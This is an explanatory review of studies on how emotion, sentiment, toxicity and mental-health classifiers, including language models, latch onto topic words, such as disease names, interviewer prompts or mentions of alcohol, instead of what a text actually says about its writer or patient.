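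For three of the collections, ISEAR, enISEAR and crowd-enVENT, researchers asked people to describe an event in which they had felt a given emotion. People asked for a sad event are likely to recall an important one, such as a death, so this method tends to link topics to emotions. SSEC contains tweets that researchers originally collected by political hashtag, and Tales contains sentences from fairy tales. The 780 Reddit posts in the sixth collection, APPReddit, are labelled for appraisals instead of emotions. Appraisals are a person's judgements about an event, such as whether they could control it.

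None of the collections came with suitable topic labels, so Wegge and Klinger used a program called BERTopic. It represents each text as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, groups texts with similar numbers and picks out the most typical words in each group. The researchers then named the groups by hand. They found between 8 and 13 topics per collection, 62 in all. Many texts fitted no group, including 2,412 of the 7,666 in ISEAR.

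To measure how strongly a topic and an emotion go together, they used normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[P(topic, emotion) / (P(topic) × P(emotion))] / −ln P(topic, emotion)

The NPMI is 0 if the two are unrelated, 1 if they always occur together, and negative if they occur together less often than chance would predict. Suppose that, of 1,000 texts, 100 are about death, 100 are sad and 50 are both. If death and sadness were unrelated, about 10 texts would be both. The ratio inside the brackets is therefore 50 / 10, or 5, and the NPMI is 1.61 / 3.00, or about 0.54.

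In ISEAR, death was associated with sadness, accidents with fear, exams with joy, and both alcohol and animals with disgust. Crowd-enVENT had similar associations, such as dogs with disgust and driving with fear, but they were weaker, perhaps because its makers had taken steps to get more varied descriptions.

### Testing classifiers on a missing topic

Wegge and Klinger next tested whether classifiers depend on these links. For each topic in a collection, they trained a classifier on texts about the other topics. They then compared its performance on the topics it had seen with its performance on the missing one. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

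F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They also tried two ways to make the classifiers depend less on topic. In word removal, they blanked out the words most typical of each topic, usually ten per topic. In gradient reversal, they penalized the network during training for keeping information that reveals the topic. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for the five collections with emotion labels.

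| Collection | Topics seen in training | Missing topic | Missing topic, word removal | Missing topic, gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR | 68 | 59 | 59 | 65 |
| enISEAR | 74 | 69 | 54 | 68 |
| SSEC | 47 | 46 | 37 | 23 |
| Tales | 85 | 84 | 84 | 82 |
| crowd-enVENT | 55 | 51 | 51 | 54 |
| Average | 66 | 62 | 57 | 58 |

Every classifier did worse on the topic missing from its training data, by 9 points on ISEAR, 5 on enISEAR, 4 on crowd-enVENT and 1 on each of the other two datasets. The drops were larger in the collections of personal events, where a topic is most likely to be associated with a typical emotion.

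A drop does not prove that a classifier had learned a false link, because a new topic also brings unfamiliar words and situations. In ISEAR, for example, the classifier trained without the texts about death did much worse on every topic, including those it had seen. The missing texts had probably also supplied useful examples of how people express sadness.

Some individual errors are more consistent with a false link between topic and emotion. A classifier that had seen no texts about death labelled a sentence about a close friend's unexpected death "joy". Wegge and Klinger suspect that the word "friends" caused the error, because ISEAR texts about love and relationships are often joyful. Word removal changed the label to "disgust", and only gradient reversal produced "sadness". When a writer described passing an exam they had expected to fail, every version of the classifier labelled the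 sentence "fear" instead of "joy".

Wegge and Klinger conclude that gradient reversal lessens topic bias, but it raised the score on the missing topic for only two of the five collections, ISEAR (by 6 points) and crowd-enVENT (by 3). It lowered the score for the other three, and the average fell from 62 to 58. Without SSEC, the average would have risen by 1.5 points.

Wegge and Klinger explain the SSEC result by arguing that the classifier had relied so heavily on topic that it had little else to use. However, withholding a topic had lowered that classifier's score by only one point, which is hard to reconcile with heavy reliance on topic. Gradient reversal may instead have removed information the classifier needed. Word removal did not help on any of the five collections, and it lowered the enISEAR classifier's score by 15 points.

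Only two of the 62 topics are illnesses. One is covid, in crowd-enVENT, where its strongest link was with the appraisal that events were outside the writer's control. That is a reasonable view of a pandemic and is not the same as fear or sadness. The other is depression, in APPReddit, which has no emotion labels. The study therefore gives good evidence that topics and emotions are linked in the training data, weaker evidence that classifiers rely on these links, and little evidence about illness in particular.

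### Tests with the names of conditions

Researchers studying bias against people with disabilities have tested neutral sentences that mention a health condition, but for toxicity or sentiment rather than emotion. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson et al., 2020) reports results from Perspective, a service that scores the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 1. "I am a person" scored 0.08 and "I am a tall person" 0.03, while "I am a person with mental illness" scored 0.62. A statement of support for people with mental illnesses scored 0.54, compared with 0.14 for the same statement about people in general.

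To go beyond selected examples, the researchers took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with phrases for people with disabilities. Phrases that disability guidelines recommend, such as "a person with depression", raised the toxicity score by an average of 0.007, while discouraged phrases, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. Even with recommended wording, some types of disability had a larger effect than others, so the low average understates the effect for some disabilities.

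Hutchinson and colleagues also looked for a source of the association in a public dataset of online comments. Annotators had labelled 21% of the comments that mentioned psychiatric or mental illness as toxic (1,030 of 4,889), compared with 8% of all comments. Commenters often brought up mental illness when discussing homelessness, guns and drugs, so a model could learn to associate mental illness with the hostility common in those discussions.

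Narayanan Venkit and Wilson built a reusable set of test sentences, the Bias Identification Test in Sentiments (BITS). The paper's abstract says the corpus has 1,126 sentences, but the tests on disability used 1,560. Five of the ten sentence templates are neutral, and the other five include an emotional word such as "frightened" or "joyful". The researchers ran the sentences through four sentiment tools (VADER, TextBlob, Google's Cloud Natural Language service and DistilBERT) and two toxicity models.

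TextBlob gave negative scores to sentences with "autistic" but not to those with "autism spectrum disorder". DistilBERT, a neural network that takes context into account, gave more extreme scores than the other tools. Its average for the sentence about being a student was −0.995 with the clinical terms and 0.612 with ordinary adjectives, where −1 is the lowest possible score. DistilBERT scored few sentences near zero, so neutral statements tended to come out as clearly positive or clearly negative, and naming a condition could change the result from one to the other.

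*Automated Ableism* (Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) used a revised version of the test that added control sentences mentioning no group, bringing the total to 1,920 sentences. These make the comparison fairer because the new list of ordinary adjectives included "good" and "great", which are already positive. Compared with the controls, clinical terms lowered the average score by 0.25 in VADER, 0.13 in DistilBERT and 0.04 in Google's tool, but had no effect on TextBlob's score.

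The clinical terms raised the toxicity scores by only 0.01. Everyday descriptions such as "mentally handicapped", "deaf" and "blind" raised them by 0.06 in one model and 0.10 in the other. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude that all the tools are biased against people with disabilities, but for the clinical names of conditions, the evidence comes from only three of the four sentiment tools.

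They also tested sentences from Twitter and Reddit discussions of disability. The sentences scored roughly neutral with the disability word removed. When a clinical term took its place, the average score was −0.27 from VADER and −0.44 from DistilBERT. The negative scores therefore came mainly from the terms, not from how people discussed disability.

We cannot infer from a negative sentiment score which emotion a classifier would assign. Öhman and Mohammad compared emotion labels with separate ratings of how positive or negative tweets were. A tweet labelled with fear was rated more negative than a tweet without that label only about 72% of the time (chance would be 50%). A tweet labelled with joy was rated more positive than one without that label about 94% of the time. The drop in VADER's score for "depression" may reflect sadness, fear, disapproval or just an unpleasant subject. None of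 these studies inserted the name of a disease such as Parkinson's into neutral sentences and recorded which emotion a classifier assigned.

### Language models and the "neutral" label

Large language models can label emotions without any training for the task. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) compared four of them with human annotators on 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, a dataset that offers annotators 27 emotions and "neutral". The researchers told the models to choose "neutral" if a comment expressed no specific emotion. They asked each model to label each comment 40 times, then compared how often it gave each label with the share of annotators who had chosen that label.

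The table shows the differences in percentage points. A positive number means that the model used the label more than people did.

| Model | Neutral | Disapproval | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +27.0 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −12.2 | +18.2 | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −3.8 | +15.6 | +1.0 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Two of the models clearly underused the label "neutral", Claude Haiku 4.5 underused it slightly, and Qwen3-8B overused it. The paper's main text groups Claude with the first two, but its full results show only slight underuse. Language models therefore do not all tend to find emotion in neutral text.

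When the models found too much emotion, it was mostly disapproval and, for Claude, also amusement. They hardly overused fear and sadness, the emotions a disease name would be most likely to suggest. However, the comments covered all kinds of subjects, and the models might still find fear in a summary of Parkinson's research. Inoshita and colleagues also deliberately included many comments on which annotators disagreed. In a quarter of the sample, no two annotators had chosen the same label, compared with about 6% of the full dataset, so the figures do not measure how often the models would err on ordinary comments. All four models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

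A much smaller model, RoBERTa, came considerably closer to the human answers after training on GoEmotions. The difference was greatest on comments where all the annotators had agreed. On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (no overlap), RoBERTa's distance from the human answers on those comments was 0.10, compared with 0.31 to 0.56 for the four language models. However, the sample came from the whole dataset, so RoBERTa may have seen some of the comments during training.

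Its advantage may also shrink on other kinds of text. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained one network to label emotions according to three different datasets and compared its predictions on the same texts. On 2,765 texts from BRIGHTER, a social media dataset, the network marked 70.8% as fearful when predicting BRIGHTER's labels and 7.6% when predicting GoEmotions labels. The two sets of predictions largely agreed on which texts were more fearful. Much of the difference came from how common the fear label was in each training set, which affected how readily the network applied it.

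The result means that any measured rate of fear labels in neutral medical writing depends on the classifier's training data and on the score at which it assigns the label. It does not show that the network reacted to topic words, since the texts were the same in both cases. Öhman and Koufakou found that a simple correction for how common each label was in training halved the average difference between the datasets' scores. The correction cannot change the order in which a classifier ranks texts, so if a disease name has made a neurologist's summary rank above a frightened patient's post, the summary will still rank higher after the correction.

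## Are people who write about mental illness mistaken for people who have it?

Developers build mental health classifiers to find people who are depressed, anxious or suicidal, whereas a sentiment tool that gives a low score to the word "depression" isn't assessing the writer's health. If a mental health classifier relies on topic words, it can wrongly identify a nurse who posts advice about panic attacks as someone who has them.

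Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, measured how often a language model mistakes people who write about mental illness for people who have it. In May and June 2025, they collected public posts from the social network Bluesky that contained words related to depression, anxiety, panic, insomnia or seeking help. They then had Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, label 9,988 of these posts 1 if the writer disclosed their own mental distress or symptoms, and 0 if not. The model received each post without the writer's profile, earlier posts or the rest of the conversation. It labeled 4,793 posts, or 48%, as 1.

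Two annotators independently checked 250 of these posts. They accepted only explicit statements about the writer's own distress and excluded news, advocacy, jokes, hypothetical statements, stories about other people and anything ambiguous. When they disagreed, they reviewed the post together and settled on one label.

| | Annotators: disclosure | Annotators: no disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama: disclosure** | 42 | 110 |
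| **Llama: no disclosure** | 1 | 97 |

Llama found 42 of the 43 real disclosures, a recall of 0.977. It also wrongly marked 110 other posts as disclosures, so its precision was only 0.276. In all, it marked 60.8% of the sample, while the annotators accepted 17.2%.

Llama and the annotators agreed on 139 of the 250 posts, or 55.6%, but much of this agreement could have arisen by chance. Two sets of labels with these proportions of positives would agree on 42.9% of posts even if they were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

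κ = (0.556 − 0.429) / (1 − 0.429) = 0.222

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Many of the false positives contained mental health vocabulary but no claim about the writer. They included awareness campaigns, posts about public figures and messages of support to someone else. Others used clinical words as metaphors, such as "depressing" to describe the news. These metaphors resemble the pager alerts that contained "CRITICAL", because in both cases the model assigned a word the wrong sense. In an awareness post, "depression" does mean the illness, but the model wrongly attributed it to the writer.

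Chhetri and colleagues do not count each kind of error, so their results do not show how many of the 110 posts came from clinicians, journalists or carers. Their rules exclude clinical information and statements about another person's mental health, so a psychiatrist's summary of the symptoms of panic disorder would be a false positive if the model marked it. Llama did not produce many false positives on every such topic. In a separate collection of posts with suicide-related words, it wrongly marked only 2 of 211 posts but missed 29 of the 65 that expressed suicidal thoughts.

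### High scores on faulty labels

Chhetri and colleagues used Llama's labels to train five smaller classifiers, which are cheap enough for volunteers to run. They tested each classifier by cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part had served as the test. The best classifier, DistilRoBERTa, reached an F1 score of 0.905, and the worst reached 0.887.

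These scores measure agreement with Llama, because Llama also labelled the test posts. Llama's F1 score against the human annotators was 0.431. A classifier that reproduced Llama's labels perfectly would score 1.0 in cross-validation and 0.431 against the annotators.

F1 is the same whichever set of labels is treated as correct, so a classifier that always agreed with the annotators on the 250 checked posts would score only 0.431 against Llama's labels. A developer who compared classifiers by cross-validation on Llama's labels would pick one that repeats Llama's mistakes over one that matches the annotators.

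Llama's labelling errors followed the vocabulary of the posts, which is easy for smaller classifiers to learn. Random errors would have done less harm, because the classifiers would have found no pattern in them and might still have learned the real distinction. Chhetri and colleagues suggest that models can reproduce a broad category of talk about mental health more easily than people can accept that category as self-disclosure. They warn against treating the high scores as evidence of clinical validity, and they did not test whether the smaller classifiers relied on particular words.

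### When few of the posts are disclosures

Llama's precision of 0.276 depends on how common disclosures were in the sample. Of the 207 posts without a disclosure, it marked 110, a false positive rate of 53%. Suppose an organisation applies the model to 10,000 posts that contain mental health vocabulary, and 500 of them, or 5%, are real disclosures. With the same recall and false positive rate, the outcome would be:

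- real disclosures marked: 0.977 × 500 ≈ 488
- other posts marked: 0.531 × 9,500 ≈ 5,048
- precision: 488 / (488 + 5,048) ≈ 9%

The sample somewhat overstates the false positive rate, because posts that Llama had marked made up 60.8% of the sample but only 48.0% of the full collection. Weighting the marked and unmarked posts by their real shares lowers the rate to about 40%, which gives a precision of about 11% at a 5% base rate. With or without this weighting, roughly nine out of ten marked posts would contain no disclosure at that base rate.

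Neither figure applies to Bluesky as a whole, because the researchers collected only posts with words about mental health. A model would presumably mark far fewer posts about football or cooking, but real disclosures would also be rarer in the full stream, so precision there could be higher or lower than 9%. The calculation fits a feed where nearly everybody writes about mental health but few write about their own, such as one with posts from charities, clinics and health reporters.

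The measurement has other weaknesses. Recall was calculated from just 43 disclosures. The annotators had backgrounds in computing and no formal clinical training. They agreed only moderately before discussing their disagreements (kappa 0.595), so some of Llama's 110 errors may be debatable. Llama-3-8B was also small and already old when the study appeared. Small language models differ widely in how often they label neutral comments as emotional, and a stronger model, or the same one with a better prompt, might make far fewer of these errors. Chhetri and colleagues call for comparisons of models and prompts.

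The annotators also judged only the posts, so a campaigner whose awareness post they marked as "no disclosure" may have lived with depression for years. Their labels can show that a post gave no grounds for a clinical inference, but finding out whether the inference was false requires a separate measure of the writer's health.

### How seldom researchers measure health separately

Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues (2023), in *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, reviewed 164 papers and found 119 adequately described datasets. Only 16 of these included known information about the users' mental health disorders. Researchers built the other 103 by searching for keywords or phrases. In 68 of the 119, the labels drew on neither this information nor clinical advice.

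An earlier review, Chancellor and De Choudhury's *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (2020), covered 75 studies of Twitter, Reddit and other platforms, published from 2013 to 2018. Twenty-five treated the communities people joined, the accounts they followed or the hashtags they used as a sign of illness, and 17 relied on people saying they had an illness. Fourteen gave people a screening questionnaire, and one used diagnostic codes from medical records. Some studies combined several methods, but 33 accepted their first proxy label without checking it further.

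Chancellor and De Choudhury also found that 25 of the studies classified posts and then drew conclusions about the people who wrote them. In these studies, a label for a post becomes a claim about a person whom nobody has examined.

Despite the criticism, some studies still assume that people have a diagnosis of depression if they belong to a depression forum or write a statement such as "I have depression", according to *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025).

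### Followers of a schizophrenia charity

In 2019, researchers first tested on diagnosed patients how useful such labels are. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues trained classifiers on four definitions of a person with schizophrenia and tested them all on the same group of people (*Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*).

For the loosest definition, they used the same method as earlier research and treated everyone who followed the Twitter account of the Schizophrenia and Related Disorders Alliance of America as a patient. The organization supports people with schizophrenia and their caregivers. A mother who followed the account for advice about her son would therefore have entered the training data as a person with schizophrenia, as would a psychiatrist or a health reporter who followed it.

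A stricter definition required people to have said on Twitter that they had a diagnosis. An even stricter one also required two psychiatrists to judge the statement genuine after reading it along with 20 surrounding tweets. The fourth definition was a clinical diagnosis. Hospitals recruited 88 patients aged 15 to 35, and the researchers added 55 volunteers whom clinicians had screened for psychiatric disorders. All of them shared archives of their Facebook or Twitter posts.

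Ernala and colleagues used random Twitter users as controls for the three proxy definitions, excluding anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia. They presumably wanted to keep patients out of the control group, but this also removed everyone who had discussed the illness without having it. Every remaining user who mentioned schizophrenia was therefore labelled "patient". This is the extreme case of the discarding process that Gardner and colleagues modelled, where r equals 1 and the word predicts the label perfectly.

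The classifiers used the 500 most common words and short phrases, plus 50 measures from LIWC. The researchers kept data from 20 diagnosed patients and 9 healthy volunteers out of training and used it for the final test.

| Definition of a patient in training | Accuracy in cross-validation | Accuracy on the 29 people | Patients recognised (of 20) | Healthy people marked as patients (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
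| Follows the charity | 89% | 21% | 2 | 5 |
| States a diagnosis | 72% | 48% | 12 | 7 |
| States a diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine | 80% | 55% | 15 | 8 |
| Has a clinical diagnosis | 72% | 76% | 14 | 1 |

The definition that did best in cross-validation did worst on real patients. Labeling all 29 people as patients would have been right 69% of the time, more often than any of the three classifiers trained on proxy labels. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff between the classes, was .20, .38 and .51 for these three and .82 for the classifier trained on diagnoses. Even the classifier trained on self-disclosures that psychiatrists had checked therefore ranked people no better than chance.

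The words that the charity classifier weighted most heavily as signs of schizophrenia included "mental health", "illness", "depression", "suicide", "stigma", "help" and "thanks". These sound more like campaigning and support than symptoms. The patients rarely used the explicit mental health terms in their own posts. One of the healthy people the classifier flagged had joked about taking a "mental screenshot" of some notes and asked whether somebody was bad for their mental health.

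The same classifier treated swearing as a sign of good health, presumably because people who follow a medical charity swear less on Twitter than random users, so it missed a patient who swore a lot. The classifier trained on psychiatrist-accepted disclosures missed a patient who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies.

Ernala and colleagues concluded that the proxy classifiers had learned the language of people who speak openly about schizophrenia and seek support on Twitter. Harrigian and Dredze later suspected much the same of depression classifiers trained on self-disclosure.

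### How much of the drop came from changing platforms

Topic words may not explain the whole failure. The proxy classifiers learned from public tweets, but 99% of the posts in the clinical study came from Facebook, and the patients' accounts were mostly private. People write differently on the two sites. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained depression classifiers on data from several platforms and found that they performed substantially worse when moved from one platform to another. They also found confounders in the datasets that can lead researchers to overestimate how well their classifiers work.

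Ernala and colleagues had tried to rule out a platform effect by comparing the words in the clinical study's Facebook and Twitter posts. The similarity between the two platforms, on a measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy volunteers, which they took as proof that the two sources were equivalent. But later in the paper they treat a similarity of 0.907 between the charity's followers and the patients as evidence of a mismatch. They computed these scores slightly differently, but the Facebook-Twitter comparison hardly justifies treating the platforms as interchangeable.

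The classifier trained on clinical diagnoses also had an advantage, because its training data came from the same hospitals and platforms as the test data. The test included only nine healthy people, so each one misclassified raises the false positive rate by 11 percentage points. The exact figures in the table are therefore not very reliable.

The change of platform can't fully explain the results, though. All three proxy classifiers were trained on Twitter data and tested on the same 29 people, yet their AUCs differed widely. The classifier whose "patients" included anyone interested in the subject had the lowest AUC. The weights also point to this labeling as a cause, and they don't depend on the test because they come from the training data.

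### The same people with two different labels

In *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, a study of depression, Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022) avoided the change of platform by keeping the people and their texts the same and changing only the label. They studied 1,006 Twitter users, most of them recruited through a website for paid online tasks. The participants filled in questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health and let the researchers analyse a year of their tweets, retweets and likes.

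The researchers first predicted each person's depression score from LIWC's counts of pronouns, emotion words and other categories. They trained a form of linear regression on 70% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The word counts explained 2.5% of the variation in depression scores. Age and gender alone explained 3.9%, and adding the word counts raised this to 4.5%.

The little the model had learned was not specific to depression. Without further training, it also explained 4.1% of the variation in generalised anxiety and 3.5% in schizotypy, a set of personality traits related to schizophrenia. A high score from this model is therefore no stronger evidence of depression than of anxiety.

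The researchers then replaced the questionnaire with a proxy label. They counted a participant as depressed if at least one post in the year contained a word beginning with "depress", as 44% had. They removed every day on which a participant had used such a word from the data, so that the classifier could not rely on the word itself. They trained one classifier on this label and another on whether the participant's questionnaire score was above a standard cut-off for depression.

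| | Label from a word in the posts | Label from the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 83.6% | 57% |
| **Recall** | 76.9% | 52% |
| **False positive rate** | 11.1% | 37% |
| **AUC** | .83 | .57 |

People who mention depression are much easier to recognise from their other posts than people who report its symptoms. A researcher with only the proxy label would have reported over 80% accuracy and might have believed the classifier detected depression. Kelley and colleagues call the problem circular because the same stream of posts supplies both the label and the evidence for it.

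Deleting those days left related words, such as "therapy", in posts from other days. The amount of text may also matter, because participants' totals ranged from 43 words to more than 160,000, and a person who writes more has more chances to use a given word at least once. Word count is one of LIWC's measures, so the proxy classifier may have partly picked out people who post a lot. If so, its accuracy would depend less on the topic than it seems to, but it still wouldn't reflect depression.

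Tweets may contain a better signal than the weak results for the questionnaire label suggest. LIWC ignores context, and a model that takes whole sentences into account might find more. Depression can also come and go within a year, while the participants reported their symptoms only once. The regression explained 4.3% of the variation among the quarter of participants with the most data. An earlier study by other researchers, with about four times as many posts per person, reached 68% accuracy with questionnaire labels. Kelley and colleagues point out that this study kept no separate group of people for the final test, which may have inflated the result.

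Only half of the participants who had used a "depress" word scored above the cut-off for depression, and many of those who had not used one did too. The error rates of the questionnaire classifiers imply, very roughly, that 45% of the whole sample scored above it, which would make the word almost useless for identifying depressed participants. The word was still slightly informative, because people who used it reported somewhat more severe symptoms on average.

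## Do models of clinical interviews and medical notes make the same error?

Models of clinical interviews and medical notes can also base a conclusion about a patient on words that do not describe the patient's condition. These words may be the interviewer's questions or, in a medical note, a remark about alcohol or the hospital's usual phrasing. The models cannot confuse a campaigner with a patient, as the Twitter and Bluesky classifiers did, because each interview or note is about one patient.

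### Detecting depression from the interviewer's questions

Many researchers who try to detect depression from conversation use DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews in North American English made at the University of Southern California. The participants, some of them US military veterans, talked to Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room. That person could choose from 191 fixed prompts, such as general questions, "uh huh", "that's great" and "could you tell me more about that?" Each participant also filled in the PHQ-8, a standard depression questionnaire, which supplies the label. The label therefore does not depend on what anyone said in the interview, unlike the proxy labels taken from people's posts.

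Some developers trained their models only on the participants' answers. Others added the interviewer's prompts as context and mostly reported higher scores. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that the prompts revealed the correct label, so they trained separate models on each speaker's words.

They used two kinds of neural network, Longformer and a graph convolutional network (GCN). Longformer is a language model that can process long texts and uses word order and context. The GCN ignores word order. It represents words and interviews as points in a network and links each interview to the words it contains. It also gives each word its own probability of belonging to the depressed group, so researchers can see which words it relies on.

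The researchers trained the models on 107 interviews and evaluated them on 35 others, 12 of them with depressed participants. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed groups. In the last row, an interview counted as depressed only if both the participant model and the Ellie model classified it that way.

| Words used | Longformer | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's | 0.72 | 0.85 |
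| Ellie's | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The combined GCN score of 0.90 was the highest anyone had reported on this dataset from text alone. But with only 35 interviews, small differences between scores mean little. The GCN scores are consistent with five misclassified interviews when the model used the participant's words, four when it used Ellie's and three when it used both. Longformer had a larger difference, with nine errors from the participant's words and five from Ellie's.

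Ellie's side of the training interviews contains only 232 different words, none of which describes how a participant felt, compared with 5,858 on the participants' side. Yet a model that saw only Ellie's words, and none of the answers, still separated most of the depressed participants from the others. That result shows something was wrong even if a model using the participants' words did better.

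### How a follow-up question gives the answer away

The GCN trained on Ellie's words relied mainly on a short stretch of each interview, usually after the halfway point, where she asked about past experiences with mental health problems. The GCN trained on the participants' words used evidence from throughout the conversation. To check this, Burdisso and colleagues cut the interviews in half and retrained Longformer. Ellie's words from the second half alone gave an F1 score of 0.84, the same as her words from the whole interview, while those from the first half gave 0.60. The participants' words gave similar scores for the two halves, 0.67 and 0.73.

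In one interview, Ellie asked, "Have you been diagnosed with depression?" The participant had been diagnosed at about age ten. Ellie then asked how long ago that was and whether the participant still went to therapy. When the participant said therapy had ended in their teens, Ellie asked why. The GCN relied on just four questions from this part of the interview. It used questions that depended on the participant's answer about a diagnosis, but did not use the diagnosis question itself, which Ellie might ask anyone.

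The model was thus relying indirectly on the participant's own disclosure of a past diagnosis. That diagnosis is evidence, since people who have been depressed before are more likely to be depressed now. But Ellie would ask the same follow-up questions of a participant who had fully recovered, and would not ask them of someone whose depression was undiagnosed. The cue also depends on Ellie's script, so in a clinic where the interviewer asks every patient about therapy, the model might classify nearly all of them as depressed.

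Burdisso and colleagues conclude that when a model uses the interviewer's prompts, a high score may be weak evidence of how well it characterises a patient's language. This casts doubt on several published results from models that had access to the same prompts, though it does not prove that each model relied on them as a shortcut.

### The test on three collections

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on DAIC-WOZ and two other collections. E-DAIC uses the same interview format, but a program rather than a human operator controls Ellie. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of them diagnosed with depression by clinicians. Its interviewers were told to say as little as possible.

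| Collection | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | GCN, participant | GCN, interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Using only the interviewers' words, Longformer reached an F1 score of 0.98 on ANDROIDS, which corresponds to two or three errors among the 116 participants. The ANDROIDS scores are averages over five rounds of cross-validation, so they depend less on a few people than the DAIC-WOZ scores do.

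It is less clear what the models learned from the Italian interviewers. The GCN relied on questions about family, work and the past week, which would suit any participant. Perhaps the interviewers knew who was a patient and spoke to patients differently, or had to prompt quiet participants more often.

The transcripts may also have contributed. ANDROIDS came without transcripts, so Watawana and colleagues made them with speech recognition software. They treated all the time outside the participant's turns as the interviewer's, including silences. In E-DAIC, which they processed the same way, the interviewer's side of one transcript includes "Thanks for watching!", which looks like a transcription error. If silences cause such errors and depressed people pause more, the interviewer's transcript would contain information about the participant's speech. Watawana and colleagues acknowledge that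 transcription and the separation of speakers could affect the comparison, but did not test this explanation.

The DAIC-WOZ result for Longformer is much weaker than the original one. In 2024, the model scored 12 points higher with Ellie's words than with the participants' words on the same 35 interviews. In the new experiment, the difference was 2 points, because the score from Ellie's words was 0.73 instead of 0.84. Watawana and colleagues say that they reproduced the earlier finding, but they reproduced only its direction, not its size.

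The table's figures are also optimistic because they come from the best of several versions of each model, chosen for their scores on these same interviews. The researchers therefore ran the chosen versions on separate test sets for DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC. On the 47 DAIC-WOZ test interviews, Longformer did better with the participants' words, scoring 0.68 against 0.53 with Ellie's. The GCN still did slightly better with Ellie's words, at 0.62 against 0.59, but both scores were 0.26 lower than in the table.

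Watawana and colleagues suggest that a context-aware model like Longformer may be less prone to rely on the prompts. On the E-DAIC test interviews, however, the same kind of model did better with the interviewer's words, scoring 0.56 against 0.40 with the participants' words. On the same interviews, the GCN was better at identifying depressed participants from their own words, with an F1 score for that group of 0.47 against 0.33 from the interviewer's. There is thus good evidence that interviewers' words can reveal who is depressed, but on unseen interviews they are not consistently more useful than the participants' own.

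### Alcohol, smoking and invented drug use

Doctors and nurses usually write medical notes in a dispassionate tone, and a model that extracts facts from a note has to work out what it records about the patient. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* had shown that changing one gender word can alter a model's answer about a disease. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied a cue closer to a topic word, testing whether a record of drinking or smoking leads a language model to report drug use that the note does not record.

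The notes were social history sections, in which clinicians describe a patient's habits, work and living conditions. They came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients, and annotators had already marked what each one recorded about alcohol, tobacco and drugs. An invented example in the paper reads, "Patient occasionally uses alcohol. Denies any illicit drug use." A model had to find the mentions of drugs and then classify the patient's drug use as current, past or absent. "Current" or "past" counted as a false positive if the annotators had found no drug use or the note left it unknown.

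Given no examples, Llama-3.1-70B falsely detected drug use in 66.2% of the notes that recorded alcohol use and 28.8% of those that did not. For smoking, the figures were 61.1% and 29.8%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 367 notes without recorded drug use, and they imply the following breakdown.

| | Smoking recorded | No smoking recorded |
|---|---|---|
| **Alcohol use recorded** | 63 of 86 (73%) | 33 of 59 (56%) |
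| **No alcohol use recorded** | 36 of 76 (47%) | 28 of 146 (19%) |

The rate of false positives for drug use is much higher for patients who drink or smoke, and highest for those who do both. Drinkers and smokers may be more likely to use drugs, but the task was to report what the note recorded. When a note left drug use unknown, the model's answer that the patient used drugs could have been true, but the note didn't support it.

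### What removing the word "alcohol" leaves behind

Sakib and colleagues removed the mentions to test whether they caused the errors. Removing the mentions of alcohol lowered the false positive rate for notes that recorded alcohol use from 66.2% (96 of 145 notes) to 55.2% (80 of 145). The mentions therefore had some effect, but most of the errors remained.

Smoking could explain part of the rest, but not all of it. Of the 145 notes, 86 also recorded smoking, and the researchers never removed both cues at once. Among the 59 notes that recorded alcohol use but no smoking, the same arithmetic gives a fall from 56% to 41% when the alcohol mentions are removed. That is still above the comparable rate of 16% for notes recording neither habit, so something else in the notes about drinkers must have made the model more likely to report drug use.

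Some evidence of drinking may have remained in the notes after the removal. The dataset's annotators marked words such as "alcohol" separately from the words that describe how often someone drinks. If the researchers deleted only "alcohol", then "Patient occasionally uses alcohol" would become "Patient occasionally uses", which sounds even more like drug use. Notes about drinkers may also mention homelessness, unemployment or past treatment more often, and the model may associate these with drugs.

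The model also wrongly reported drug use for 19% of the notes that recorded neither drinking nor smoking, so those habits do not explain all of its errors. It may have mishandled phrases such as "denies any illicit drug use", which contain the word "drug" but report no drug use.

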